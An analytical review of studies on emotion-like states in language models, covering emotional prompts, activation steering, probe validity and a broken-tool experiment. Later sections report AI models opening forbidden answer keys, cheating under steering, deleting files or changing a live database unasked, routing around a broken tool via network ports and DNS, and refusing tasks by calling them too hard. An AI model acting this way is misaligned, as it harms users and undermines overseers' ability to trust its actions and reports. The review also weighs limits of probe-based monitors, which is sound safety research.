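The researchers extracted directions for eight emotions and trained probes that used only those directions to classify tweets as positive or negative. The probes were right 89% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one. The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the activations and had the models classify tweets themselves. This reduced accuracy more than removing random directions with a matched effect on the activations, by 2.4 percentage points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger one. For film reviews, the extra loss was under one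 point and not significant. The models may have had the same information elsewhere in their activations, but they depended on these directions much less than the probes' accuracy would suggest.

Keeman's pairs could be used to test whether an emotional scene influences an unrelated choice. Researchers could show a model either the empty college fund or the growing one, then offer it the same gamble in both cases. If the scene puts the model in an anger-like state, its choices should differ between the two versions. No published study appears to have run this test, but several have tested parts of it.

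### Choices after emotional scenes

Prompts that name an emotion can have very large effects, but the model may just be following a cue. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, had Qwen3-4B choose between a certain payment and a gamble. When the prompt told the model to be afraid, it almost never gambled, even when gambling was worth more on average. Steering it towards fear had a smaller effect, and the model still took the payoffs into account. The researchers illustrate the difference with a prompted model reasoning that it should avoid gambles because the user wants it to show fear.

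Scenes that don't name the emotion weaken this cue. In the experiment closest to the test above, Ho and colleagues had models write such scenes before playing the Iowa Gambling Task. Three human readers identified the intended emotion in an average of 95% of 80 scenes, so the scenes did convey emotion. But only two of 48 comparisons of scores and profits between the anger and neutral conditions were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

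A small effect remains possible. Profit was lower with anger in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and playing method. The average difference was about 6% of the starting money, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. With so few runs per condition, the individual comparisons would usually miss an effect of that size.

The scenes also contained some emotional cues. The paper's example of an angry scene includes the word "frustration", and during the game the scene appeared as the model's answer to the question "How are you feeling right now?" This setup encourages the model to play someone in that mood, so even a clear effect might have come from role-play.

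*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) shows why it also matters that the neutral group wrote no scene. A prompt meant to induce gratitude scored 4.85 on a check of whether it had worked, compared with 3.75 for a control prompt. On a later measure of concern, the two prompts scored 6.51 and 6.49, compared with 6.07 for no prompt. Compared only with no prompt, the gratitude prompt would seem to have increased concern, but the control prompt increased it about as much. The later measure was a rating rather than a choice, and the scores may have been too close to the top of the scale to show a further increase.

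### Failure, threats and losses

Experimenters can also create a bad situation directly. Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma's answers, and Gemma then opened a forbidden answer key more often. The rejections didn't need emotional language, but Gemma's replies contained it, which may have contributed to the increase. A model that keeps getting answers wrong also has a practical reason to open an answer key.

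Other studies have the same difficulty. In one of Usman's coding conditions, the user warned that the project would be cut if a benchmark didn't pass. In another, the user said that the system was down and losing real users every minute. These messages describe a threat and an emergency mostly without emotion words, but they also give the model practical reasons to take a shortcut.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes models playing a slot machine. After a loss, some made it their new goal to win back the original money and used this to justify betting much more. This resembles a gambler chasing losses, but the new goal alone could also explain it, without any affect-like state. It would help separate these explanations to have the model lose at the slot machine and then make a decision that doesn't involve money.

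Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used amounts of money to compare models' predicted feelings with their choices. They asked the models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. The models also chose between guaranteed amounts and gambles with two equally likely outcomes.

When rating one outcome at a time, eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains close to the positive maximum, while its ratings of large losses averaged about half the negative maximum. If these ratings guided its choices, it should have given more weight to gains than to losses.

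Most of that asymmetry disappeared in the choices. The models weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as equal gains, while people weight them about twice as heavily. For the two models that Marks and Vollberg studied most closely, predictions of a model's choices based on its own ratings weren't reliably better than predictions based on the money alone.

The format of the questions may explain much of this apparent dissociation between reported feelings and choices. The models compared options when they chose, but they had rated each outcome alone. When the same two models rated all the outcomes together, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. The preference for gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly in Kimi K2.5. The models also never won or lost anything, so the experiment tested whether they use predictions about feelings, not whether a loss changes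 their state.

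## Emotional prompts that change tone but barely change accuracy

The easiest way to test whether emotion affects a model's work is to add an emotional sentence to the prompt. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried this with 11 sentences, such as "This is very important to my career". They called the method EmotionPrompt and tested it on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, across 45 tasks. They reported relative gains of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple tasks, and 115% on BIG-Bench, a harder set.

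Both figures depend on the best of the 11 sentences. The table shows some of the average scores across the six models. On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 means guessing and 100 means expert performance.

| Tasks and prompts | Original prompt | Average of 11 sentences | Best of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
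| BIG-Bench, human-written prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

When the prompt contained no examples, adding an emotional sentence raised the Instruction Induction score by only 0.33 points on average, and it lowered GPT-4's average score from 80.75 to 78.96. The 115% gain is the average of a 17% gain with human-written prompts and a 213% gain with machine-written prompts, whose scores started barely above guessing.

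Picking the best of 11 sentences can also make a useless one look helpful. If none had any effect and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would still be about 3.2 points above the true score on average. Choosing the sentence on one set of questions and testing it on another would remove this advantage.

Some of the sentences weren't especially emotional. One asked for a confidence score, and another, "Are you sure?", might simply make a model check its answer.

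Li and colleagues also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions. Emotional prompts raised the ratings for quality, truthfulness and responsibility by 10.9% on average. In one of the two cases where the emotional prompt did worse, GPT-4 used more definite words, such as "completely" and "will not". So these prompts can change a model's wording, but the participants didn't rate how emotional the answers were.

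### Six emotions and six benchmarks

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, had GPT-4o write a short sentence for each question, expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. One of the sad sentences is "I feel like crying over this mess." They put each sentence before its question and left the question unchanged. The main experiment tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks, which covered school maths, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense, social situations and a mix of hard reasoning problems.

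Average accuracy usually changed very little. Maths was among the least affected subjects, and the results for it also include GPT-OSS:

| Model | No emotion | Lowest with an emotion | Highest with an emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | 94.62% (surprise) | 95.42% (sadness) |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | 94.62% (anger) | 95.12% (happiness) |
| Qwen3 | 93.93% | 93.74% (surprise) | 94.15% (happiness) |
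| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | 92.87% (anger) | 94.90% (happiness) |

The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. On the common-sense questions, emotional sentences tended to lower accuracy slightly.

On medical questions, stronger wording, such as "I am extremely afraid" instead of "I am afraid", had only a small further effect for any of the emotions. Sentences written by graduate students gave similar results to those written by GPT-4o, although that comparison used only 219 questions and could have missed a difference of several points.

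The maths benchmark could have detected a drop in accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues paraphrased the questions, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 7.8 points, probably because of the rewording rather than the emotion. The benchmark had much less room to show a gain, because the models already answered about 95% of the questions correctly.

Zhao and colleagues also tried choosing an emotion for each question. They recorded which of the six emotional sentences led to a right answer on each training question, then trained a small network, EmotionRL, to predict the most useful emotion from the question's meaning. On new questions from five benchmarks, EmotionRL did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, and often better. They conclude that the variation between questions in which emotion helps isn't just noise.

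I'm not convinced that emotion is responsible, though. Any six additions to a prompt would change some answers, and a network might learn to choose among those too. Training the same network to choose among six emotionally neutral sentences would be a good control.

### Did the tone change?

Zhao and colleagues scored only whether the answers were right. The tone may not have changed either, so their result doesn't show that tone can change without accuracy changing. The emotional sentences also expressed the *user's* feelings, which a model can recognise without entering a similar state.

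Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, came closer to measuring both. They added emotional sentences to factual questions and to requests for feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems. GPT-4o mini answered with and without the added sentence, then judged which piece of feedback was more positive. A score of 0.5 means the sentence made no difference. These are the results for sentences that GPT-4o mini wrote:

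| Emotion in the prompt | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Positivity of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93.0% | 92.9% | 0.50–0.56 |
| Joy | 90.0% | 90.8% | 0.52–0.66 |
| Insecurity | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.22–0.27 |
| Encouragement | 89.0% | 89.5% | 0.61–0.73 |

Patel and colleagues found that insecure prompts led to less positive feedback on a poem in more than 70% of comparisons, while accuracy stayed at 92%. The two measures come from different tasks, so they don't show whether tone can change without affecting accuracy on the same task. More positive feedback might also mean a more favourable verdict on the poem rather than a warmer tone. GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. Sentences written by people had smaller effects on positivity. The study included no significance tests.

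A better check is to have people rate the emotion in the text. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steering an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at several strengths. Participants first had to identify the main emotion in at least three of five test passages. The 190 who remained rated each reply for all six emotions, from 0 to 7.

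| Steered emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Steering clearly changed the tone for five emotions but not for surprise. Without checking the tone, someone who found that steering towards surprise had no effect on choices might have reported a dissociation between tone and behavior.

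Under steering towards anger, human readers noticed much more anger, along with some disgust and sadness. An automatic classifier mostly missed this change, with its anger score rising only from about 0.05 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual readers often disagreed, but the average of ten readers was fairly reliable for every emotion except surprise.

Diallo and colleagues didn't measure choices. Their method would be most useful for replies that contain both a decision and free text, because readers could then rate the tone of the same reply that records the choice.

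### Choices with no right answer

Emotion can change choices without changing accuracy. A frightened person might turn down a good bet but still know that seven times eight is 56. Similarly, pain steering made Qwen delete photos without lowering its score on factual questions.

Tak and colleagues compared emotional prompts with steering on choices that have no right answer, mainly in Qwen3-4B. In one task, the model could take a certain payment $S$ or a gamble that paid $G$ with probability $p$. They fitted its choices with

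$$P(\text{gamble}) = \sigma\big(\tau\,(pG - S) + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, as in the DPO loss. The slope $\tau$ measures how strongly the model responds to the payoffs, and $b$ measures its general willingness to gamble. An emotion could make the model more cautious by lowering $b$, or make it ignore the payoffs by bringing $\tau$ close to zero.

Emotional prompts made the model much less sensitive to the payoffs. Telling it to be angry made it gamble more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the certain payment. As with fear, steering had smaller effects and left the model responsive to the payoffs.

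On other tasks, the two methods sometimes had quite different effects:

| Task and emotion | Typical effect in people | Emotional prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unknown odds, sadness | Less avoidance | Slightly more avoidance | Less avoidance |
| Bets with a possible loss, fear | More sensitivity to losses | Rejected every bet | Required an extra gain to accept any loss |
| Welfare payments, anger | Lower payments | No consistent change | Higher payments |

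Some of the effects did resemble those in people. Qwen rejected more unfair offers when sad or disgusted, gave away more money when sad, and chose harsher punishments when angry. Neither method had a clear effect on stereotyping.

Tak and colleagues judged tone only from samples of the model's reasoning. In these samples, the prompted model reasoned calmly about how fear should affect its choice, while the steered model sounded frightened. If this held across all trials, steering would produce the more fearful tone but prompting would produce the more fearful choices, and no single state could explain both. But the prompted model may only have been following the instruction to act afraid.

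Two studies recorded both language and choices, though neither steered emotions. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model towards altruism changed its rhetoric and made it give more in games where it could share up to $100. Steering it away from altruism made it slightly more selfish at low strengths, but at higher strengths it offered more in two of the three games. Under very strong steering, the model's stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its choice.

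Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered Llama-3.1-8B to be more polite while it bargained as a buyer. Compared with a model given only instructions, indirect requests rose from 24% to 37% and directness fell from 30% to 19%, but the price improved only slightly. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing a clear change in tone with little change in outcome, although the outcome also depends on the seller.

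### When opposite effects cancel out

An average can stay the same even if an emotion affects many answers. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions about social situations, with and without an angry sentence:

| Questions (invented) | Right without anger | Right with anger |
|---|---|---|
| 500 about arguments | 400 | 430 |
| 500 about making friends | 400 | 370 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

Anger raises accuracy by 6 percentage points on one type of question and lowers it by 6 on the other, so the average doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues think this kind of cancellation often explains their near-zero averages. To show that it has happened, researchers would have to choose the question types in advance, or find the pattern in one set of questions and confirm it in another. They would also need a neutral sentence as a control, because any added sentence may change some answers.

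The same problem affects choices. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* reports two measures for a set of economic games. One is the average size of the change in a model's choices, regardless of direction. The other counts a change as positive if it goes in the direction expected from research on people, and negative if it goes the other way. The table gives both as fractions of the possible range, for models that reasoned before choosing.

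| Model | Size of change: emotions | Size of change: random | Expected direction: emotions | Expected direction: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.393 | 0.401 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.297 | 0.305 | 0.021 | −0.004 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Steering with a random vector changed the choices about as much as steering with an emotion did, so the large changes are not evidence that emotion matters. The small shift in the expected direction is better evidence, but it does not appear in Gemma.

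But a shift of zero on the second measure doesn't prove that an emotion has no specific effect on Gemma. The emotion might consistently change Gemma's choices in ways it doesn't change people's, and the changes could cancel out across games.

### What an equivalence test adds

A finding of "no significant difference" may only reflect imprecise data, whereas an equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is negligible. Researchers first choose $\delta$, the largest effect they would consider negligible. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect and check whether it lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This amounts to two tests at the usual 5% level, one to rule out a decrease larger than $\delta$ and one to rule out an increase that large.

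Suppose a model answers the same $n$ questions with and without an emotional sentence. The sentence turns $b$ right answers wrong and $c$ wrong answers right. When $b$ and $c$ are similar, the change in accuracy and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Here are two invented studies with $\delta$ set at 2 percentage points:

| Questions | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in points | 90% interval | Negligible? |
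|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 8 | 0.0 | −3.3 to 3.3 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 80 | 72 | −0.4 | −1.4 to 0.6 | Yes |

The smaller study finds no change in accuracy but can't rule out a change of 3 points, whereas the larger study finds a slight drop and shows that the effect is negligible.

Zhao and colleagues don't report an equivalence test, but their maths results would probably pass one. The benchmark's standard test set has 1,319 questions. If they used all of them, even a cautious calculation, which treats the two sets of answers as independent, rules out changes in accuracy of more than about 2 points in the three main models.

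In the bargaining experiment by Chebrolu and colleagues, the average price improvement rose from 0.40% to 0.52%. It can be hard to decide whether such a change is negligible, because it is only 0.12 percentage points but a relative increase of 30%.

To test for a dissociation, researchers could base $\delta$ on the effect they would expect if tone and choices shared a cause. For example, seven rejections raised Gemma's rate of misbehavior by 16 percentage points, so they might set $\delta$ at 4 points and treat any smaller change as negligible. If the model misbehaves about half the time and the true effect is zero, they would need about 2,700 independent trials per condition for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 4 points in either direction.

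## A broken tool and a message of reassurance

In an experiment from May 2026, the emotional sentence came after the model had failed many times, rather than before it started work as in the studies of emotional prompts. The experimenters gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, tasks that required a command-line tool, which they had broken so that it never worked. Trying again couldn't help, so the sensible choice was to stop and tell the user.

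They also ran emotion probes on the model's activations. Two of their messages had similar effects on the probe readings, but the model gave up far more often after one than after the other.

### The five messages

The experimenters waited until the model's uncertainty about the next token had stayed high for a while, which usually took eight to ten attempts. Then they sent one of five messages, or no message. They ran each of 50 tasks under all six conditions, for a total of 300 runs.

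Four of the messages vary in content and voice:

| | Impersonal voice | First-person voice |
|---|---|---|
| Technical content | A notice about the fault | Someone speaking as "I" describes the fault |
| Reassuring content | A notice that recognises the difficulty and mentions the option to stop | Someone speaking as "I" recognises the difficulty and tells the model it can stop |

Both reassuring messages also say that the model is not to blame and is accepted whatever the outcome. The fifth message contains the words of the first-person reassurance in scrambled order, so it makes no sense.

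### What changed

| Message | Runs in which the model gave up | Rank by attention received | Change in emotion probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 50 (8%) | – | – |
| Technical, impersonal | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5th | Little |
| Scrambled | 4 of 50 (8%) | 1st | Little |
| Technical, first person | 6 of 50 (12%) | 4th | Little |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 7 of 50 (14%) | 2nd | Large |
| Reassuring, first person | 18 of 50 (36%) | 3rd | Large |

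The model made about 27 attempts per run after the first-person reassurance and 31 to 33 in the other conditions. It almost never cheated in any condition, so the experiment can't show whether reassurance makes a model less reckless.

Both reassuring messages moved seven of the eight probes in the same direction. Overall, the readings shifted away from "desperate", "hopeful" and "stubborn" and towards "resigned", "sorry" and "calm". The calm reading averaged 0.58 after the first-person reassurance and 0.60 after the impersonal one, compared with 0.31 to 0.39 after the other three messages. The model's uncertainty about the next token also fell after both reassuring messages, to a little over half its level in the other conditions.

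### Three stages, or one state of varying strength

The experimenters think the model processes a message in three stages. Surprising wording attracts attention, reassuring content changes the internal state, and the model acts on that state only if someone seems to be addressing it in the first person.

The results separate attention from behavior because the scrambled message received more attention than the first-person reassurance but led to fewer abandoned runs. A single quantity that increases both attention and abandonment therefore can't explain the results.

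The evidence for separating the internal state from behavior is weaker, because the two reassuring messages roughly tie on the probes instead of reversing their order. A plot of the readings over whole runs also shows that the impersonal message moved most of them only part of the way to the levels they reached after the first-person message. A single state could therefore explain both results if it was stronger after the first-person message. The best evidence against this explanation is the calm reading, which was just as high after the impersonal message, so extra calm probably didn't make the model give up more often.

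The experimenters also think the change in the probe readings was necessary for the change in behavior. But they changed only the messages, so they don't know whether the internal state affected what the model did. They could test this by sending the first-person reassurance while using steering to hold the eight readings at their usual level. If the model still gave up in 36% of runs, the change in those readings wouldn't be necessary for it to stop.

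### How strong the combined effect is

The claim that reassurance and a first-person voice work together depends on an interaction, meaning that the combination does more than the two separate effects added together. Compared with the impersonal technical message, first-person voice alone added 4 percentage points and reassurance alone added 6. Adding both to the 8% baseline predicts 18%, but the model gave up in 36% of runs. The interaction is

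$$I = (36 - 14) - (12 - 8) = 18 \text{ points}.$$

If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points. The experimenters' test for abandonment wasn't significant either ($p = 0.107$). Their test for the number of attempts was barely significant ($p = 0.046$).

The number of attempts adds little independent evidence, since a model that gives up stops making attempts. The experimenters first predicted an effect on cheating and switched to persistence after finding almost no cheating, so a p-value of 0.046 on persistence is weak support for the interaction.

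However, the gap between the probes and behavior requires only a difference between the two reassuring messages, not the interaction. That difference was 22 points, with a margin of about 16, and it remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though again only just ($q = 0.047$).

It's less clear whether the impersonal reassurance affected behavior. The model gave up 6 percentage points more often with it than with no message, and the margin of error is about 12 points, so the true increase could be as large as 18 points.

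### Reassurance or permission

Both reassuring messages include permission to stop, and the technical ones don't, so the model may have responded to the permission rather than the comfort. Its replies fit this explanation fairly well. After the first-person reassurance, one reply began "Understood. I'll stop trying to access the bash tool", as if the model had received an instruction.

The wording of permission to quit can greatly change how often a model quits. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks in which a mistake could do harm. Qwen3-8B quit 3% of the tasks when told it could quit whenever it wanted, and 35% when given a list of situations in which it *must* quit, such as being unable to rule out negative consequences. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 34% to 72%, but Llama 3.1 8B almost never quit under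 either prompt. Neither prompt contained reassurance.

The experimenters' best reply is that the impersonal reassurance also gave the model permission to give up, yet it did so in only 14% of those runs. Permission alone also has little effect on many agents. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents stop an analysis when an earlier step has failed, reports that 12 of 13 agents given permission to stop still made the right decision less than half the time at points where they should have stopped.

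But the first-person message gave permission more directly ("You can stop if you want") than the impersonal one did ("The option to stop is available"). The experimenters acknowledge that this difference might explain part of the result. It may not account for all 22 points, because it is a much smaller change than the one Bonagiri and colleagues made, which turned an option into an order.

The obvious next experiment would treat permission as a third factor, adding "You can stop if you want" to the first-person technical message and removing it from the first-person reassurance. If the technical message then made the model give up in about 36% of runs, there would be little reason to think that comfort mattered.

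Models also don't always use permission sensibly. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. Allowing agents to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, often without waiting to see whether the tool would recover. When the tool failed three times and then worked, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real results. In the broken-tool experiment, the tool never recovered, so giving up was always right. A version in which the tool starts working after 15 attempts would show whether reassurance improves the model's judgment or just makes it quit.

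The model's persistence when it received no reassurance may not reflect emotion either. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, a failed command becomes more likely once it is in the transcript. Among four possible commands, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of this increase came from the presence of the command's text, whatever the error message contained. Qwen3.5-4B is larger, but some of its 30-odd attempts could be the same kind of copying, and a high "stubborn" reading doesn't rule this out.

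### Probes trained on stories

The experimenters trained their probes on short stories written by people, then used the probes on a model working with a command-line tool. The probes' 99.3% accuracy applies only to the stories.

High accuracy also doesn't show what else affects a probe. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to detect negative product reviews, using data in which negative reviews were usually written in the first person. In Qwen2.5-7B, a group of probes with nearly equal accuracy responded differently when Klein added or removed a word like "I" without changing the opinion. Their scores moved by 11% to 22% of the gap between positive and negative reviews.

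In the broken-tool experiment, the first-person technical control left the readings near baseline, so the word "I" isn't enough to move them. The probes gave different readings for the original message and its scrambled version on all eight emotions, which rules out a simple effect of vocabulary. The averaged word vectors in *World Properties without World Models* would be identical for those two messages because they ignore word order.

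The probes could still be responding to the topic of the message. A story character who accepts defeat and stops trying is likely to be resigned, so a message about accepting failure may raise the "resigned" reading whether or not the model is in that state. The messages that raised "calm" also raised "alarmed", which is hard to explain as simple relief. The "alarmed" reading was about −1.7 after both reassuring messages and between −1.9 and −2.05 after the other three.

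There is good evidence that directions built from stories can carry over to technical work. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested their task badness direction on a sentence that reported how many times a fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The reading rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise with the number of seconds. The same test would suit the eight emotion probes. For now, the main reassurance is that the messages ranked in a similar order when read at the last token of the context, although the differences were smaller.

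### The same readings, a different state

The earlier experiments mostly compared a model's wording with its choices. This one mainly compares an internal pattern that researchers can read with what the model does, and expressed emotion plays only a small part. The experimenters examined the model's final messages in the 43 runs where it gave up, and a single coder who knew the conditions judged all of them coherent. The messages tended to copy the style of whatever the model had received. After the impersonal reassurance, for instance, they referred to a "system notice".

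Eight matching readings leave a lot of room for such a gap. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the model's activations after the two reassuring messages, and $v_1, \dots, v_8$ are the directions that the probes read. All eight readings match exactly whenever

$$v_i \cdot (h_1 - h_2) = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 8.$$

The activations consist of thousands of numbers, so they can meet these eight conditions and still differ in almost every other respect. Peiris likewise points out that Anthropic's probes can't detect anything at right angles to all 171 emotion directions. Two states might therefore have the same emotion readings even if only one included "someone has told me to stop."

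The two reassuring messages probably had something in common inside the model, because the other three messages didn't produce the match and the model's uncertainty also fell after both reassuring ones. But what they shared wasn't enough to make the model stop.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how a probe can miss what drives behavior. They studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B and split the model's activations into thousands of smaller features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features from this overlap changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of probe-aligned features outside the overlap changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's reading changed most when they removed the probe-aligned features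 outside the overlap. If the emotion probes work similarly, the impersonal reassurance could have changed mainly the features the probes read, while the first-person one could also have changed features the model uses to decide.

Models also fail to act on conclusions that don't involve emotion. When their search tool kept failing, the agents tested by Zhang and colleagues called its results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped searching and answered on only 1 of 292 questions. Even with a running count of useless results in the prompt, agents didn't use the count to decide when to stop. So the broken-tool result may be an example of a general weakness in turning what models represent into a decision to stop.

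A monitor that used only emotion probes would therefore have treated the two reassured groups much the same, although the model gave up more than twice as often in one as in the other. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen3.6-27B. In 73% of the runs without cheating, task badness at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. A rise in task badness within a run was more useful. Given one run with cheating and one without, it identified the run with cheating 77% of the time.

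## Emotional language in reasoning traces and the actions that follow

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers or acts. If an agent is about to delete someone's files, the trace may be the only warning, so it matters whether a despairing sentence in the trace is related to the deletion.

The text can be emotional or calm, and the action can change or stay the same. "Changed" should mean different from what the same model would have done after different text, but a single transcript can't show that, so the table uses the rougher standard of whether the action suited the task. The table also counts ordinary replies, since an agent's messages to a user can precede an action just as its reasoning can.

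| | Action didn't suit the task | Action suited the task |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional text | Gemini wrote that it couldn't be trusted and deleted its code | Claude Mythos Preview got angry at its own slips, then usually recovered |
| Calm text | Claude Sonnet 4.5, steered towards desperation, cheated without sounding desperate | Gemma, after Shah's consistency training, stayed calm under rejection and didn't delete itself |

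The best-known case of emotional text accompanying a destructive action involves Gemini, which also refused to continue and recommended another assistant. Soligo and colleagues cite incidents like this as evidence that such behavior can already disrupt a model's work. But Gemini had also failed repeatedly at the task, and a calm programmer might delete code after that many failed fixes. It would help to know whether Gemini had started planning to delete the project before it began insulting itself.

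### The triangle with two areas

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an example from training in which the model had to find the area of a triangle. The model repeatedly calculated 24, which was correct, but kept writing 48. Its reasoning trace includes "AAGGH" and "I think a demon has possessed me", and its final answer was 48.

Anthropic found that a memorised answer explains this error better than distress does. The training data had the wrong answer for this problem, so the model had received a higher reward for saying 48. Anthropic also traced the output back through the model's internal features and found that one for saying "48" was active while the model was still processing the question, before it expressed any distress. The memorised answer probably caused the wrong answer directly, and caused the emotional text by conflicting with the model's arithmetic.

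Anthropic calls this behavior "answer thrashing". It reports in the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the behavior also happens with things like variable names in code, so wrongly marked answers aren't the only cause. It occurred in roughly 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6.

Across 40 examples, Mythos Preview's internal readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when it first gave the wrong answer. They stayed high while it struggled and returned to normal when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" moved in the opposite direction. This timing suggests the error set off the emotional reaction, although the reaction could still affect what the model did next.

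The model usually recovered and completed its task, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list. Researchers could check whether the emotion readings were higher before it gave up than before it recovered, but a stronger conflict could both raise the readings and make the model more likely to give up.

### 847 failed commands

In another case from the Mythos Preview card, the model had a simple question to answer, but the command-line tool it needed returned no output. The model tried 847 times. The "frustrated" reading peaked within roughly the first dozen attempts, while "desperate" rose gradually. The model tried to get information out through filenames, network ports and DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up web addresses. It also wrote code comments such as "# This is getting desperate". Towards the end, the "sorry" reading rose as the model repeatedly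 drafted an apology for not being able to answer.

The text, the internal readings and the actions all changed together, as the internal-state account predicts. But each failure also ruled out another ordinary approach, so even a model with no affect-like state would have to try stranger methods by the 500th attempt. "Desperate hack" is also a common phrase among programmers, and the "desperate" reading may have risen partly because the model was writing the word "desperate".

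What a model writes about its intentions can also differ from what it does next. While struggling with an unprovable inequality, Mythos Preview wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" several times and said it was giving up, but it carried on and then went over a trivial version of the proof 56 times.

Mythos Preview did abandon other tasks. *Section 5*, an outside summary of the card's chapter on model welfare, mentions several reported cases in which the model claimed a task was too difficult and refused to continue. These refusals may be more common than reported.

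### Calm text before a harmful action

The clearest example of calm text before a bad action, the cheating by the steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, is artificial.

Evidence from ordinary use of Mythos Preview is less direct. In coding sessions at Anthropic, an early version sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked or changing a live database in response to a question. Anthropic compared the steps before these actions with the steps before the model stopped to think in similar transcripts. On average, readings for positive emotions were higher before the destructive actions, and those for negative emotions were lower. Anthropic didn't score the tone of the text, so these cases may not belong in the calm row of the table, but they suggest that an alarm triggered by distress would miss many destructive actions.

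Internal signs of distress can also appear without emotional text. In Opus 4.6, a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also in many long traces that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5% of training episodes. But an active panic feature behind a calm trace need not change what the model does. In the broken-tool experiment in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (Santana and Vico, 2026), impersonal reassurance changed the emotion readings but left behavior close to the baseline.

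### When a hard task causes both

A hard task can produce both emotional text and a bad action. Here is an invented example in which emotional text has no effect on what the model does:

| Tasks (invented) | Emotional traces | Bad actions after them | Calm traces | Bad actions after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary tasks | 40 | 2 (5%) | 760 | 38 (5%) |
| 200 hard tasks | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
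| All 1,000 tasks | 140 | 42 (30%) | 860 | 78 (9%) |

Overall, bad actions are more than three times as common after emotional reasoning traces as after unemotional ones. But the rates are identical when the tasks are equally difficult, which suggests that removing the emotional sentences would not change how often bad actions occur.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, links difficulty to expressed distress in transcripts from the later stages of training. Responses with high uncertainty and repeated changes of answer were three to five times as likely to express distress. Anthropic estimates that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress. The rest occurred on tasks that were hard or had answers that were hard to check.

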